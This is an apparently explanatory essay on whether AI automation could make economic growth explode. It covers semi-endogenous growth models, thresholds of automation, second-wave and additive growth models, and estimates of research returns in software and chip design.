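American research effort has grown by about 4.3% a year since the 1930s. With λ = 1 and the β of 3.1 that Bloom and colleagues estimate, that can sustain TFP growth of about 1.4% a year. Actual TFP growth averaged a little over 1.6% and gradually slowed, as one would expect if it started above the sustainable rate. If research effort grows by only 1% a year, roughly in line with population, the formula gives the long-run rate of 0.3% that Jones calculated.

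The fall to 0.3% would take a long time, because the existing researchers would keep working and research would get harder more slowly as progress slowed. If the growth of research effort dropped from 4.3% to 1% tomorrow, technology would still be growing by about 0.8% a year after 25 years, 0.6% after 50 and 0.45% after a century.

Almeida, Naudé and Sequeira (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Discovery of New Ideas*, ask whether AI could prevent this decline. They model AI as either a tool that makes researchers more productive, an addition to the effective number of researchers, or an aid to building on earlier ideas. Their simulations, based on American data, produce explosive growth only for unusual combinations of parameters, and they conclude that an explosion isn't imminent. But they look only at the production of ideas, because they rule out artificial general intelligence,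 which they say "still only exists in the realms of science fiction". This restriction matters because the model is at least as sensitive to automation in factories and offices as in laboratories.

### Machines that do research

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019) treats AI as the latest stage of an automation process that goes back to the spinning jenny. In the paper's model, production and research each consist of many tasks. People do each task until it can be automated, and then machines do it. Machines already do some research tasks, such as sequencing genomes and solving equations.

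Machines are capital, so a growing economy can pay for more of them. Machines that do research would therefore restore the loop between output and research that Alexander and Davidson describe.

A version of their model with one kind of technology has two equations:

Y = A · K^k · L^(1−k)

growth rate of A = c · A^(−β) · K^x · L^(1−x)

Y is output, K is capital, L is labour and c is a constant that sets the scale. The exponents k and x are the shares of production and research that capital does, and λ is 1. They depend on how much work machines have taken over:

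k = α + f_Y · (1 − α)

x = γ + f_A · (1 − γ)

- α is capital's share of production today. (The letter often stands for the scale constant in the idea production function, which is c here.)
- γ is capital's share of research today, such as computers and laboratory equipment.
- f_Y is the fraction of the human work in production that machines take over.
- f_A is the fraction of the human work in research that machines take over.

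To see when machines alone can make growth explode, suppose the number of people stays constant. If the economy invests a fixed share of its output, capital grows roughly in proportion to output, so

K ∝ A · K^k, and therefore K ∝ A^(1/(1−k))

Better technology raises output, which pays for more machines, which raise output again. If capital's share of production is 0.4, doubling technology eventually raises capital 3.2-fold. Putting this into the second equation gives

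growth rate of A ∝ A^(x/(1−k) − β)

Two forces compete in the exponent. The term x/(1−k) reflects the extra research that better technology pays for, and β reflects how much harder research has become. If the first is larger, each advance raises the growth rate and growth explodes. Multiplying both terms by 1 − k, which equals (1 − α)(1 − f_Y), gives the condition for explosive growth:

β(1 − α)(1 − f_Y) < γ + f_A(1 − γ)

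*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) derives the condition in much the same way. The derivation takes a shortcut by ignoring that capital falls behind output during an explosion, because machines take time to build. A full proof has to account for this lag. Aghion and colleagues published a proof with an error, which Phil Trammell found and corrected, but the threshold was right. *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth* (Jones, 2026) presents a simpler proof, which ChatGPT 5.2 Pro produced when Charles Jones gave it the problem. Wear and tear doesn't change the threshold either, since machines lose only a fixed percentage of their value each year, which becomes negligible once growth is fast enough.

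Aghion and colleagues use the model to show that growth can explode without complete automation. In their example, machines do half the work in both production and research, and β is 0.5. With β = 3.1, the same economy would be far from meeting the condition for explosive growth, because the left side would be 1.55 and the right side only 0.5. Their general conclusion still holds, but their example makes an explosion look much easier than the evidence on research productivity suggests.

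### How much automation an explosion would take

Suppose β is 3.1, labour's share of production is 0.6 and capital's share of research is 0.1. Before any further automation, the left side of the condition is 3.1 × 0.6 = 1.86 and the right side is 0.1, so the economy is far from explosive growth.

Even if machines take over all research, growth doesn't explode, because the right side rises only to 1, which is still less than 1.86. Each doubling of technology then lets the economy buy 3.2 times as many machines but makes research 8.6 times harder, so the growth rate falls by 63%.

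With research fully automated, the rest has to come from production. The condition becomes 1.86 × (1 − f_Y) < 1, which holds once machines have taken over about 46% of the work humans do in production. If they take over 60%, each doubling of technology leads to 18 times as many machines, which more than makes up for the greater difficulty and roughly doubles the growth rate.

| Human research work that machines take over | Human production work they must also take over |
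|---|---|
| None | 95% |
| Half | 70% |
| All | 46% |

These percentages are shares of wages. Machines would have to take over tasks that now account for 46% of the wages paid in production, which could mean a few well-paid occupations or many badly paid ones.

The top row shows that growth could explode even with people still doing most of the research. If machines did nearly all production, they could build more machines without more workers. Trammell and Korinek also find that fully automating production would reliably raise growth a great deal, while the effect of automating only research is less certain. The case for explosive growth therefore depends less on automating research than discussions of AI scientists often suggest.

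Automated research could still matter indirectly. Trammell and Korinek point out that it would probably bring forward the invention of machines that can do everything else. If so, an economy that had automated only research might not stay that way for long.

The threshold also depends on how hard research is. If λ differs from 1, it multiplies the right side of the condition, so λ and β matter only through their ratio, r = λ/β, which measures the returns to research. The figures above imply that r is about one third, but according to Trammell and Korinek, correcting for the falling average ability of researchers, as Ekerdt and Wu do, raises it to about three fifths. The left side then falls from 1.86 to 1.0, so automating all research would bring the economy to the threshold without any further automation of production. Trammell and Korinek think the higher r may suit AI better, since developers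 can run many copies of their most capable model.

### Faster growth without an explosion

Automation below the threshold still raises the steady growth rate, provided the population is growing. The "loop gain", a term from the proof that Jones presents, helps explain this. It is the fraction of an improvement in technology that comes back as further improvement after the extra output has paid for more capital and research.

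With the figures above, 1% better technology eventually raises capital by 1.67%. Today, 1% more capital would eventually raise technology by only 0.1 ÷ 3.1, or 0.03%. The product of these two effects is the loop gain, about 5%, which means that an improvement in technology leads to a further improvement only 5% as large. If machines did all research, the first further improvement would be 54% as large as the original, the second 29%, and so on. Together, these further improvements would add up to a little more than the original.

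If population grows by n a year, the steady growth rate of technology is

(n/β) ÷ (1 − loop gain)

The formula for human researchers, with λ = 1, is the special case in which the loop gain is zero. The table shows steady growth when population grows by 1% a year.

| Human research work automated | Human production work automated | Loop gain | Growth of technology, % a year | Growth of output per person, % a year |
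|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| All | None | 0.54 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| All | 20% | 0.67 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| All | 40% | 0.90 | 3.1 | 8.6 |
| All | 47% or more | Above 1 | Explosive | Explosive |

Automating all research roughly doubles steady growth. Trammell and Korinek get a smaller increase, from a third of the population growth rate to half of it, because they use a simpler equation in which output depends only on technology and labour.

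Growth rises very steeply near the threshold, so people who disagree modestly about how much of the economy machines can take over can make very different growth forecasts. At 8.6% a year, output per person doubles about every eight years, although this growth is not explosive in the strict sense.

Growth would take generations to settle at these long-run rates. If the population stopped growing, growth would eventually fade away unless automation reached the threshold, though partial automation would delay this.

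In the first few decades, the number of machine researchers would matter more. Trammell and Korinek estimate that the stock of Nvidia chips in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers if AI software were as capable and efficient as the human brain. That is roughly the number of human researchers in the world, and the chips' total computing power has doubled about every ten months. The United States spends less than 2% of its GDP on information-processing equipment, so spending could rise much further. Trammell and Korinek therefore expect that automating research could bring a period of rapid growth even if the long-run rate rose only moderately.

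### Two opposite effects of a high β

Taken alone, the slowdown suggests that extra researchers achieve very little. But it could also be explained by a high β. In that case, the extra researchers sped up progress while their work became harder, and growth would have been much slower without them.

On this reading, the number of researchers limits growth. Trammell, in *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation*, says that in a standard version of the model, the developed world is already growing about as fast as it can, so machines that could do research would speed growth up dramatically. A high β therefore lets optimists accept the evidence on research productivity and still argue that more researchers would make a large difference.

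But a high β also reduces what each added researcher achieves. Suppose technology is growing by 1.4% a year when research effort suddenly rises tenfold and then stays constant. With λ = 1, growth jumps to about 14% whatever the value of β, but its path after that depends heavily on β.

| Years after the increase | Growth with β = 0 | Growth with β = 1 | Growth with β = 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14% | 14% | 14% |
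| 5 | 14% | 8.2% | 4.4% |
| 10 | 14% | 5.8% | 2.6% |
| 20 | 14% | 3.7% | 1.4% |

After 20 years, technology is 16 times its starting level if β is 0, as in Romer's model, but only 3.8 times if β is 1 and 2.1 times if β is 3.1. In the last case, growth has returned to its initial rate, even with ten times as much research. For any given rise in research effort, growth accelerates less when ideas get harder to find than it does in Romer's model.

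The growing difficulty of finding ideas is not in itself a reason to expect more from AI. It helps explain why researchers are scarce, but it also means the world would need many more of them. At β = 3.1, research effort has to grow by 31% a year to keep technology growing by 10% a year.

That would be impossible with human researchers, but it is far slower than the fivefold annual growth in MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative scenario. Such growth is hard to sustain because, once computing takes a large share of the economy's investment, the supply of machine researchers can grow only as fast as output and improvements in technology allow. The condition for explosive growth describes when those two sources are enough.

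A lower β makes the condition much easier to meet. If β were 1, the left side would be 0.6 today, and automating a little over half of research would be enough for an explosion. If β were 0, the left side would be 0, and the condition would hold now because capital already contributes to research. Growth should then have been accelerating for decades, which is another reason to doubt Romer's original assumption.

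### The assumptions behind the 46% threshold

The 46% threshold assumes that extra machines can fairly easily make up for a shortage of people in tasks that still need them. The equations above are Cobb–Douglas, which means the elasticity of substitution is exactly 1. If people still did a tenth of the research work, enough extra machines could always offset a shortage of researchers.

This is probably the weakest assumption. When the elasticity is below 1, Aghion and colleagues find that growth explodes only if machines can do every task, because scarce human labour otherwise limits growth. A single round of automation in research then raises the level of technology, but raises its long-run growth rate only if ideas don't get harder to find. Continuing automation can raise long-run growth, because a constant number of researchers can concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks. Jones and Tonetti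 also find that growth speeds up only slowly when tasks are hard to replace.

If the elasticity were above 1, researchers would no longer be essential, so ordinary investment could make growth explode without any AI. Aghion and colleagues take this as a reason to focus on elasticities below 1.

The model also gives AI and human researchers the same β. Aghion and colleagues suggest this may be partly wrong, because AI might avoid the burden of knowledge, though it would still face the shortage of easy discoveries that Thorstad stresses.

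Trammell and Korinek mention another way in which β could be lower for machines. New ideas often combine old ones, and a human brain can consider only a few at once. Larger AI systems could search through larger combinations. λ might also be higher, because extra spending on human research adds separate brains that communicate slowly, whereas extra spending on AI can buy one larger system. But AI research may need information that only real economic activity produces, such as how a new machine performs in daily use. In that case, even a vast number of virtual researchers would have to wait for the economy to produce it.

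The standard model's predictions also depend on treating all technology as one thing, though research gets harder much faster in some fields than in others. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several kinds of technology separately and predicts explosive growth with only modest automation outside software.

Natural resources seem less likely to prevent a growth explosion in the near term. Trammell and Korinek put the share of income going to natural resources below 5%, and find that a constraint this small wouldn't stop growth from exploding if machines did all production and a reasonable share of research. But if resources became much harder to replace as output grew, growth would eventually slow even in a fully automated economy.

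The equations also leave out the incentives to do research. In an appendix, Aghion and colleagues consider inventions that take two steps, the first by machine and the second by a person. If AI speeds up the first step, each invention replaces the last one sooner, so inventors have less time to profit from their work. They then invest less in the human step, and growth can slow down or even stop. This result assumes that the human step remains essential and that profit is the only reason to take it, but it shows that more research may not get done even when AI increases the capacity for it.

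The speed of any acceleration is harder to predict than its eventual size. Trammell and Korinek note that Bloom and colleagues estimate the ratio of λ to β but cannot tell whether both are high or both are low. Suppose research effort is growing by 4.3% a year and then rises tenfold overnight. Technology eventually becomes 2.1 times as advanced as it would otherwise have been, whether λ = 1 and β = 3.1 or λ = 0.1 and β = 0.31. But it gets 45% ahead of its old path in about six years with the first pair of values and about 150 years with the second.

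## Other growth models that fit the same history

The standard model explains flat growth and rising research effort by assuming that research gets harder as technology advances. Its forecasts about AI could be wrong if that isn't the reason. The main rival explanation is that research is as easy as ever, but researchers spread themselves over more and more products. A few economists doubt that technology ever tended to grow by a constant percentage.

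### More people, more products

Second-wave endogenous growth models date from the late 1990s. Young (1998), in *Growth without Scale Effects*, took the main idea from Seabury Gilfillan, who noticed in the 1930s that inventors often solve the same problem in many ways at about the same time. Gilfillan had read of 20 devices that did the job of James Watt's guide for a piston rod, and of 18 radically different methods of contraception. Young argued that a larger market supports more of these parallel solutions. Consumers gain from the variety, but each solution needs its own researchers to keep improving it.

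Suppose that 100 researchers can improve any product by 2% a year, and 200 researchers by 4%.

| | Researchers | Products | Researchers per product | Yearly improvement in each product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 1,000 | 10 | 100 | 2% |
| Later | 20,000 | 200 | 100 | 2% |

If research effort rises 20-fold and growth stays at 2%, dividing growth by total effort would show a 20-fold fall in research productivity, even if each researcher improves a product as quickly as before.

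Howitt (1999) explains in *Steady endogenous growth with population and R & D inputs growing* that new products split up the growing demand. The reward for improving any one product therefore doesn't rise with population, so researchers don't crowd into the old products.

Variety also adds a little to growth. If products substitute for each other fairly easily (an elasticity of substitution of 4), doubling their number makes people about 26% better off. Population growth of 1% a year then adds about a third of a percentage point to growth in output per person. If the population stopped growing, that part would disappear but the 2% would continue, whereas in the semi-endogenous model growth would fall toward zero.

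The example works only if products multiply as fast as researchers. American research effort has grown by about 4.3% a year and the population by about 1%. If the number of products had grown only as fast as the population, research per product would have risen greatly, and growth should have risen with it. Defenders of these models cite a 2006 study by Laincz and Peretto, who found that the number of research workers per American firm had been roughly stable.

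Steady growth also requires that improving a product never gets harder, so β for each product must be exactly zero. Charles Jones points out that every theory of steady growth needs an exact proportion of this kind somewhere. Small departures from zero hardly matter in practice. If β were 0.1, growth that began at 2% would still be about 1.7% after a century.

### Why product studies don't settle the matter

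The fall in research productivity that Bloom and colleagues found in chips, seeds and drugs seems to refute the second-wave explanation.

Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues (2026) reply in *Resetting the Innovation Clock* that each product can run out of improvements even if the economy as a whole does not. Film cameras developed from simple boxes into single-lens reflex models until little remained to improve. Then digital cameras arrived, with sensors and software that engineers had barely begun to work on.

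In one model, existing firms improve their products until, at a random time, they run out of ideas. Other products then overtake theirs, and they eventually close. New firms enter with products that can still be improved. A researcher who followed one product would see research productivity collapse, even though the economy kept growing. With figures chosen to match American data, output per person grows 2% a year, or 1.78% if the population stops growing.

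This depends on new products starting close to the current average quality. If every new product started from the same low level, each closure would erase the progress made so far. Growth would then depend on adding products, and therefore on population, as in a semi-endogenous model.

The effect of AI in this model depends on which kind of research it helps. If AI halved only the cost of improving existing products, long-run growth would rise to about 6.4%, provided each product can be improved that fast. If it also halved the cost of inventing new products, the number of products would double and long-run growth would stay at 2%. People would be about 26% better off, a one-time gain similar to that from doubling research effort in the semi-endogenous model.

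The reply explains some of the evidence better than the rest. It can explain why research productivity falls inside firms, because firms in the model run out of ideas. But a product in the model can be improved for only about four years on average, whereas chip makers kept doubling transistor counts for more than four decades. The heart disease figures are also hard to explain this way, because they already include the gains from replacing old treatments with new ones. A defender could answer that there are now more treatments, so each gets a smaller share of the trials.

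The narrow studies may only show that the product was exhausted, and the broad ones that researchers spread out. A better test would follow research spending as it moves from old products to new ones and check whether its productivity recovers. Aghion and colleagues leave tests with detailed product data to future work.

### The trouble with too many products

Phil Trammell found a stranger problem with second-wave models. Nearly all of them imply that an economy could grow explosively just by making fewer kinds of products. He describes the problem in "Endogenous Growth and Excess Variety" and summarises it in *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation*.

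The later economy in the example has 20,000 researchers and 200 products. If it dropped half the products, the loss of variety would cause a one-time fall in output of about 21%. But each remaining product would have 200 researchers and would improve by 4% a year, indefinitely. If the economy kept only ten products, output would fall by nearly two thirds, then grow by 40% a year and overtake its old path in about three years. Every further halving reduces output by the same 21% and doubles the growth rate again. The models put no lower limit on the range of products, so output could become infinite in an arbitrarily short time.

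Researchers can't switch fields instantly, and nobody can halve the number of products for ever. But Trammell argues that even a modest move in this direction would bring huge gains, and any country, or even a single firm or charity, could have tried it. *The Extreme Inefficiency of the Schumpeterian Solution to Scale Effects* (2026), a Stanford working paper, estimates that under standard assumptions, permanently cutting variety to early modern levels would be worth as much as a roughly hundredfold rise in living standards. It seems unlikely that everyone has overlooked such a large gain.

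Trammell sees two ways out, and they have very different implications for AI.

**Crowding on each product.** Extra researchers on one product may achieve very little. Young's model, the earliest in Trammell's list, assumes this, which makes it the only one there that avoids the problem. In the model, the labour a firm needs rises exponentially with the improvement it makes in one period. Suppose a period is 20 years and the model's cost parameter is 2. Making a product 50% better, or about 2% a year, then takes 2.7 times as much labour as leaving it unchanged. Tripling its quality takes 55 times as much, and a tenfold improvement takes 66 million times as much. Putting 20 times as much labour into each product would therefore raise its yearly improvement from 2% to less than 6%, rather than to the 40% that a proportional increase would give.

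In the extreme case, there is a limit to how fast anyone can improve a product. Trammell finds this fairly plausible, since perhaps no team, however large or brilliant, could double the efficiency of an assembly line in five minutes. Growth would still speed up after full automation, because robots could build more robots and would gradually get better at it. But the growth rate could rise only exponentially, so it would never become infinite in finite time. If a fully automated economy began by growing 10% a year and efficiency could improve by at most 2% a year, growth would reach 20% after 35 years and 40% after 70.

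**Wasted research.** Alternatively, most human research may have duplicated earlier work, because each entrepreneur needs a product of his own to make a profit. AI researchers that coordinated better could then produce extremely fast growth by concentrating on a few products. They wouldn't need to build anything, or to be smarter or more numerous than human researchers were generations ago. Trammell thinks this is much less plausible, and if it were true, it is hard to see why no government has managed even a little of this coordination.

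Aghion and colleagues added a maximum speed to their model after Trammell and Charles Jones pointed out the problem, setting it high enough that firms never reach it in normal conditions. This fixes the problem, but it also means that economists can't infer the limit from past growth, and the limit could determine how much AI would raise growth.

The Stanford paper calls such severe crowding "empirically questionable" and concludes that the spread of products is probably not the main reason growth hasn't accelerated. Trammell guesses that most of the long fall in research productivity comes from research getting harder as technology advances, but he won't dismiss second-wave models while many growth theorists still accept them.

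### Growth by constant amounts

In *Additive Growth* (2023), the economist Thomas Philippon questions the history that all these models try to explain. He argues that TFP grows by a constant amount each year, not a constant percentage. If American TFP was 1 in 1947, it has risen by about 0.025 every year since. That was 2.5% growth at first, but only 1.25% after 40 years, when TFP had doubled, and 1% after 60 years. On this view, American TFP has not slowed down, because the yearly gain has stayed the same.

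In *Is Growth Additive?*, Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) fitted constant-amount and constant-percentage growth to 1947–83 and projected both to 2019. (This is Callum Jones of the Federal Reserve, not Charles Jones.) The constant-amount projection stayed close to the actual figures, while the constant-percentage projection ended up far too high. Constant amounts also gave better ten-year forecasts in 22 of 23 countries. But they don't explain every slowdown. In the first version of his paper, Philippon (2022) noted that the amount added to euro-area TFP each year had fallen since the late 1990s.

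Chance is a possible but weak explanation for the American result. Philippon simulated 5,000 histories in which growth was exponential, with random ups and downs. In only 2% of them, growth by constant amounts fit better than growth by a constant percentage by as wide a margin as in the real data. The share was 4% among histories in which growth happened to slow. But this compares only those two models. In a semi-endogenous model, growth also slows when research effort doesn't rise fast enough, and Callum Jones and colleagues admit that they couldn't reject models that curve upward more gently than an exponential.

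They also concede that their finding doesn't solve the puzzle of research productivity. They infer that β is close to 1, which would mean that a constant number of researchers adds a constant amount each year. But Bloom and colleagues found that research effort rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s. If the yearly addition stayed the same, something must have cancelled out the extra effort.

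The effect of AI suddenly making research effort ten times as large depends on why annual additions to productivity stayed constant as research effort grew. Extra effort may add nothing, in which case λ is zero. It may also add a lot, but research has become much harder. With λ = 1, a constant addition since the 1930s implies a β of about 3.6, a little above the 3.1 that Bloom and colleagues found. Or formal research may be a poor measure of how many people have useful ideas, as Philippon suggests, since it covers only a fraction of innovation. In his model, the number of new ideas can be proportional to the number of people who might have them, in which case ten times as many inventors would add ten times as much each year.

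The table shows the level of TFP after a tenfold jump in effort. TFP starts at 1 and was growing by 1% a year before the jump, and effort stays constant afterward.

| Years after the jump | Extra effort adds nothing | Research gets harder (β = 3.6) | Additions rise tenfold (β = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 20 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 3.0 |
| 50 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 6.0 |

The same 90 years of steady additions fit all three columns, so they are very weak evidence about what a large increase in research would do. The first column seems the least likely, because it would mean that nearly all the growth in research since the 1930s was pointless.

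The yearly additions to TFP have also jumped before. Philippon finds that they rose around 1650, more than fourfold around 1830, and about ninefold around 1930, and he links the last jump to the spread of electricity. The ninefold figure is probably too high, because he switches from British to American data in 1930. American data alone show a rise of about 3.5-fold. A jump of that size today would lift American TFP growth from about 0.8% to 2.9% a year, after which it would start to decline again. Neither kind of forecast predicted the jump around 1930 or can show whether AI will cause another.

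### What depends on the choice of model

| Model | Constant number of human researchers | Far more research, but people still needed in production | Machines do all research and production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-endogenous, β = 3.1 | Growth fades | Fast growth that fades unless research keeps increasing | Explosive growth |
| Second-wave, with a maximum speed for each product | Steady growth | More products, and somewhat faster growth at most | Growth rate rises without limit, perhaps slowly |
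| Second-wave, with research wasted on variety | Steady growth | Explosive growth if researchers concentrate on few products | Explosive growth |
| Additive, with ideas in proportion to researchers | Growth fades | Fast growth that fades unless research keeps increasing | Explosive growth |

Every model in the table predicts faster growth if machines can do everything, even if research doesn't speed up, because the number of workers would no longer limit output. Slow growth in the past is therefore weak evidence against fast growth after full automation, whichever model is right.

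The models differ most on the effect of automating research alone. In the semi-endogenous model it brings a burst of growth, but in a second-wave model it might mostly bring more varieties of the same goods. Second-wave models also don't predict that growth will fade if the population stops growing. The threshold at which growth explodes, with machines doing all research and 46% of the human work in production, applies only to the semi-endogenous model with a β of 3.1.

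Forecasts of AI's effects on growth agree with one another partly because they share that model. Trammell says that people in the effective altruism movement, who have written many of these forecasts, have nearly always used it. He attributes this partly to chance, such as Charles Jones's long-standing interest in AI and the fact that Tom Davidson and Trammell find the model convincing.

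## How quickly returns to research fall in software and chips

The 46% threshold is based on the assumption that research gets harder at the same rate in every field. It uses a β of 3.1, which is an average for the whole American economy. But AI companies are starting by automating their own work, which is mostly software research, and chip design may follow. If research gets harder more slowly in those fields, growth could explode with far less automation.

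Fields are easiest to compare by their returns to research, r = λ/β. For the whole economy, r is about 0.32. For chips, β is about 0.2, so r is about 5, though it is roughly 7 under the narrow definition of chip research and 4.6 under the broad one. Software seems to lie in between, but there is much less data on it.

### Estimates from chess engines and computer vision

Researchers usually measure software progress by efficiency. If a new program gets the same result as an old one with half the computing power, efficiency has doubled.

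The simplest estimate of r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, calculate this for computer vision, software that recognises what is in a picture. The computing power needed for a given accuracy halved every nine months between 2012 and 2022, so efficiency grew by about 92% a year, compounded continuously. The number of people publishing on the subject grew by about 64% a year, which gives an r of 1.45.

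This shortcut works only if efficiency and research input have both grown steadily for a long time, and it fails badly for chess. The open-source chess engine Stockfish became 55% more efficient each year, while the number of tests its developers ran grew by 23% a year, which gives a simple ratio of 2.4. But Stockfish improved unevenly, with a large jump in 2020 when it began to use a neural network. When Erdil and colleagues fitted the full idea production function to 255 measurements of the engine's strength, allowing for such jumps, they estimated r at only 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15.

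Few fields have records as detailed as Stockfish's. For four other fields, Erdil and colleagues started with a very wide range of possible values and narrowed it using a single average rate of progress for each.

| Field | Median r | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) | 1.6 | 0.5–3.7 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 | 1.3–6.9 |
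| Linear programming (an optimisation method) | 1.1 | 0.2–3.1 |

*GATE* (2025), which describes a model of AI automation from the research group Epoch AI, summarizes these results as a value of about 1.25 for software.

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, added language models, the kind of AI most likely to do research. Measuring research effort by the number of published papers, they got central estimates of about 1.3 for computer vision and 1.9 for language models. Both ranges are wide. The range for language models is about 1.1 to 3.2, and the range for computer vision includes values well below 1.

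They also tried a second method, based on spending and staff at OpenAI since late 2022. Computing power for research grew by about 1.3 a year in continuously compounded terms (130%), staff by 0.85 and software efficiency by 1.1. They give computing power two thirds of the weight, because it takes about two thirds of the research budget. That gives

r = 1.1 ÷ (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

The same authors' estimate from papers is almost twice as high as their estimate from a laboratory's own inputs. Software's returns are probably around 1, perhaps slightly above.

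The figure for the whole economy is also uncertain. When Erdil and colleagues fitted the equation to the American data that Bloom and colleagues used, they couldn't rule out that research effort had no effect on productivity. Research effort and productivity rise so smoothly together that 67 years of data contain about as much information for separating λ from β as three independent observations would. If research effort does drive productivity, r is about 0.25 to 0.32, but Erdil and colleagues say that anyone who believes it does must have reasons other than these data. In the chess data, by contrast, the same test finds a clear link between testing and progress.

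### Why 1 matters for software

Suppose AI does all software research and the number of chips stays fixed. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. That raises the growth rate of software by a factor of 2^λ, but research also gets harder, which lowers the growth rate by a factor of 2^β. Progress speeds up if λ is larger than β, that is, if r is above 1. Writers on AI call this acceleration a software intelligence explosion.

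The chess estimates are λ = 0.39 and β = 0.48, so each doubling of efficiency would multiply the growth rate by about 0.94. The median estimates for computer vision are λ = 1.41 and β = 0.99, so each doubling would multiply the growth rate by about 1.34. After ten doublings, the growth rate would be 56% of its original value under the chess estimates and 19 times its original value under the computer vision estimates.

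The difference is huge in the long run, but an r just below 1 doesn't slow progress much. Even with the chess values, software would still be improving at more than half its original speed after becoming a thousand times more efficient. An r of 0.32 would slow it much sooner.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues that r is probably above 1. It estimates that the efficiency of language models doubles about every six months, midway between eight months for training and under four months for the cost of running them. These figures mostly leave out new abilities, which may matter more than doing old tasks more efficiently. But the report also cites a study of algorithms in general, in which close to half of the types examined had hardly become more efficient in decades,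 so software does not always improve as quickly as language models have so far.

All these calculations assume that AI has already taken over the research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) concludes that AI hasn't yet raised productivity in AI research enough for an explosion, though newer systems are probably getting close.

### Several kinds of technology at once

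Treating the stock of chips as fixed is a useful simplification, but better AI could help design chips, and a richer economy could buy more of them. Davidson and colleagues include these effects in a single model that covers software, computer hardware, all other technology, and the production of ordinary goods.

The supply of AI labour depends on how efficient the software is, how good the chips are and how much the economy spends on chips. Raising any of these provides more AI labour for the others. For example, better software lets the same computers do more chip research, and the better chips can then run more software researchers. Davidson and colleagues call this the technological feedback loop. The model also includes the economic loop, in which extra output pays for more computers.

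Growth becomes explosive if

f_Y + f_S·r_S + f_H·r_H + f_A·r_A/(1−α) > 1

- f_Y is the fraction of human work in production that AI has taken over.
- f_S, f_H and f_A are the same fractions for research on software, hardware and all other technology.
- r_S, r_H and r_A are the returns to research in those three fields.
- α is capital's share of production.

Each term is the part of a 1% increase in AI labour that comes back through one channel. In software, 1% more AI labour raises research effort by f_S per cent, which eventually raises efficiency by f_S·r_S per cent. Chips work the same way. In production, output eventually rises by f_Y per cent, and spending on computers rises with it. Other research raises general technology by f_A·r_A per cent. Output rises by more than that because the economy also accumulates capital, so the last term has 1 − α in its denominator.

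The sum is the loop gain for the whole economy. If AI isn't used in software or chip research, the condition reduces to the one-sector version, and the threshold is still about 46%.

The next table uses r_S = 1, r_H = 5, r_A = 0.32 and α = 0.4.

| What AI automates | Loop gain if AI does all of it | Automation needed for an explosion |
|---|---|---|
| Software research only | 1.0 | Practically all |
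| Chip research only | 5.0 | 20% |
| Other research only | 0.53 | Not enough even at 100% |
| Production only | 1.0 | Practically all |
| All four equally | 7.53 | 13% |

Davidson and colleagues likewise find that automating software alone would require nearly full automation, whereas about 13% automation is enough if it happens in every sector. The 13% threshold is much lower than the one in the one-sector model.

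In their simulation, which they calibrate to trends in AI progress, AI does all software research but only 5% of the work elsewhere. With the values in the table, the loop gain is

0.05 + (1 × 1) + (0.05 × 5) + (0.05 × 0.53) ≈ 1.33

Software alone would only just reach the threshold, but adding the 5% elsewhere takes the economy well past it. Even if software's returns were 0.7, the total would be slightly above 1. Davidson and colleagues find that the simulated economy reaches a singularity within six years, at which point the equations give infinite output.

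The condition determines whether growth eventually explodes, but not the six-year timing, which depends on how fast each technology is improving at the start and how much researchers duplicate each other's work. A loop gain of 1.01 also counts as explosive, but the acceleration could be too slow for anyone to notice for a long time.

### How much depends on chips

Chips account for 5 of the 7.53 points in the loop gain, so the 13% threshold depends mostly on the estimated returns to chip research. That estimate is based on the growth in transistor counts from 1971 to 2014, and physical limits are now ending that trend. The threshold would rise to about 28% if the returns to chip research fell to 1, and to about 40% if chips couldn't improve at all.

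This is a serious weakness in the 13% figure, but it affects the simulation less. With software research fully automated, 5% automation elsewhere and no progress in chips, the loop gain is still 1.08. This requires software's returns to be 1, though. If they were 0.9, the loop gain would be just under 1.

Chip research may also be hard to automate, since engineers have to make and test their designs in very expensive factories. But 20% is a small share of the work, and AI might be able to do that much using only tasks done outside the factory.

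Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives about a 50% chance that the software loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself, 65% for better chip technology and 80% for producing more chips. These figures are subjective estimates. The loops with the higher probabilities would also take longer to get going, because factories take years to build while software can change in days.

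### Evidence from human researchers

The estimates for software are based on research done by a growing number of people. Ho and Whitfill are fairly harsh about the data, including their own.

Counting only papers on language models leaves out useful work from neighbouring fields, such as the computer vision research to which the residual connections common in language models owe a lot. Counting only staff and computers at AI companies also leaves out academic research. Academic research has probably grown more slowly than the companies, so including it would lower the measured growth of research effort and raise the estimate of r. Leaving it out therefore makes an explosion look less likely than it is. Ho and Whitfill also have only an average rate of progress for language models, so they have to assume that the rate has been constant.

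The equation may also be wrong for an intelligence explosion, which would multiply research effort by thousands within a few years. Jones designed it for an economy in which research effort grows by a few per cent a year. It implies that enough researchers could make any amount of progress in five minutes, but researchers have to wait for experiments to finish, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones.

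The equation also does not distinguish more researchers from better ones. Ho and Whitfill point out that infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, would probably achieve very little. Greater intelligence might be worth far more than greater numbers, which would raise the returns. But intelligence may also have grown much more slowly than efficiency, in which case measuring progress by intelligence would lower them.

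They propose experiments to settle some of this. A company could randomly give researchers different computing budgets and see how much each group discovers, or test how often methods that work in small models still work in large ones. But a test at the largest scale costs as much as training a leading model, so only a few companies could run one.

### Experiments need computing power

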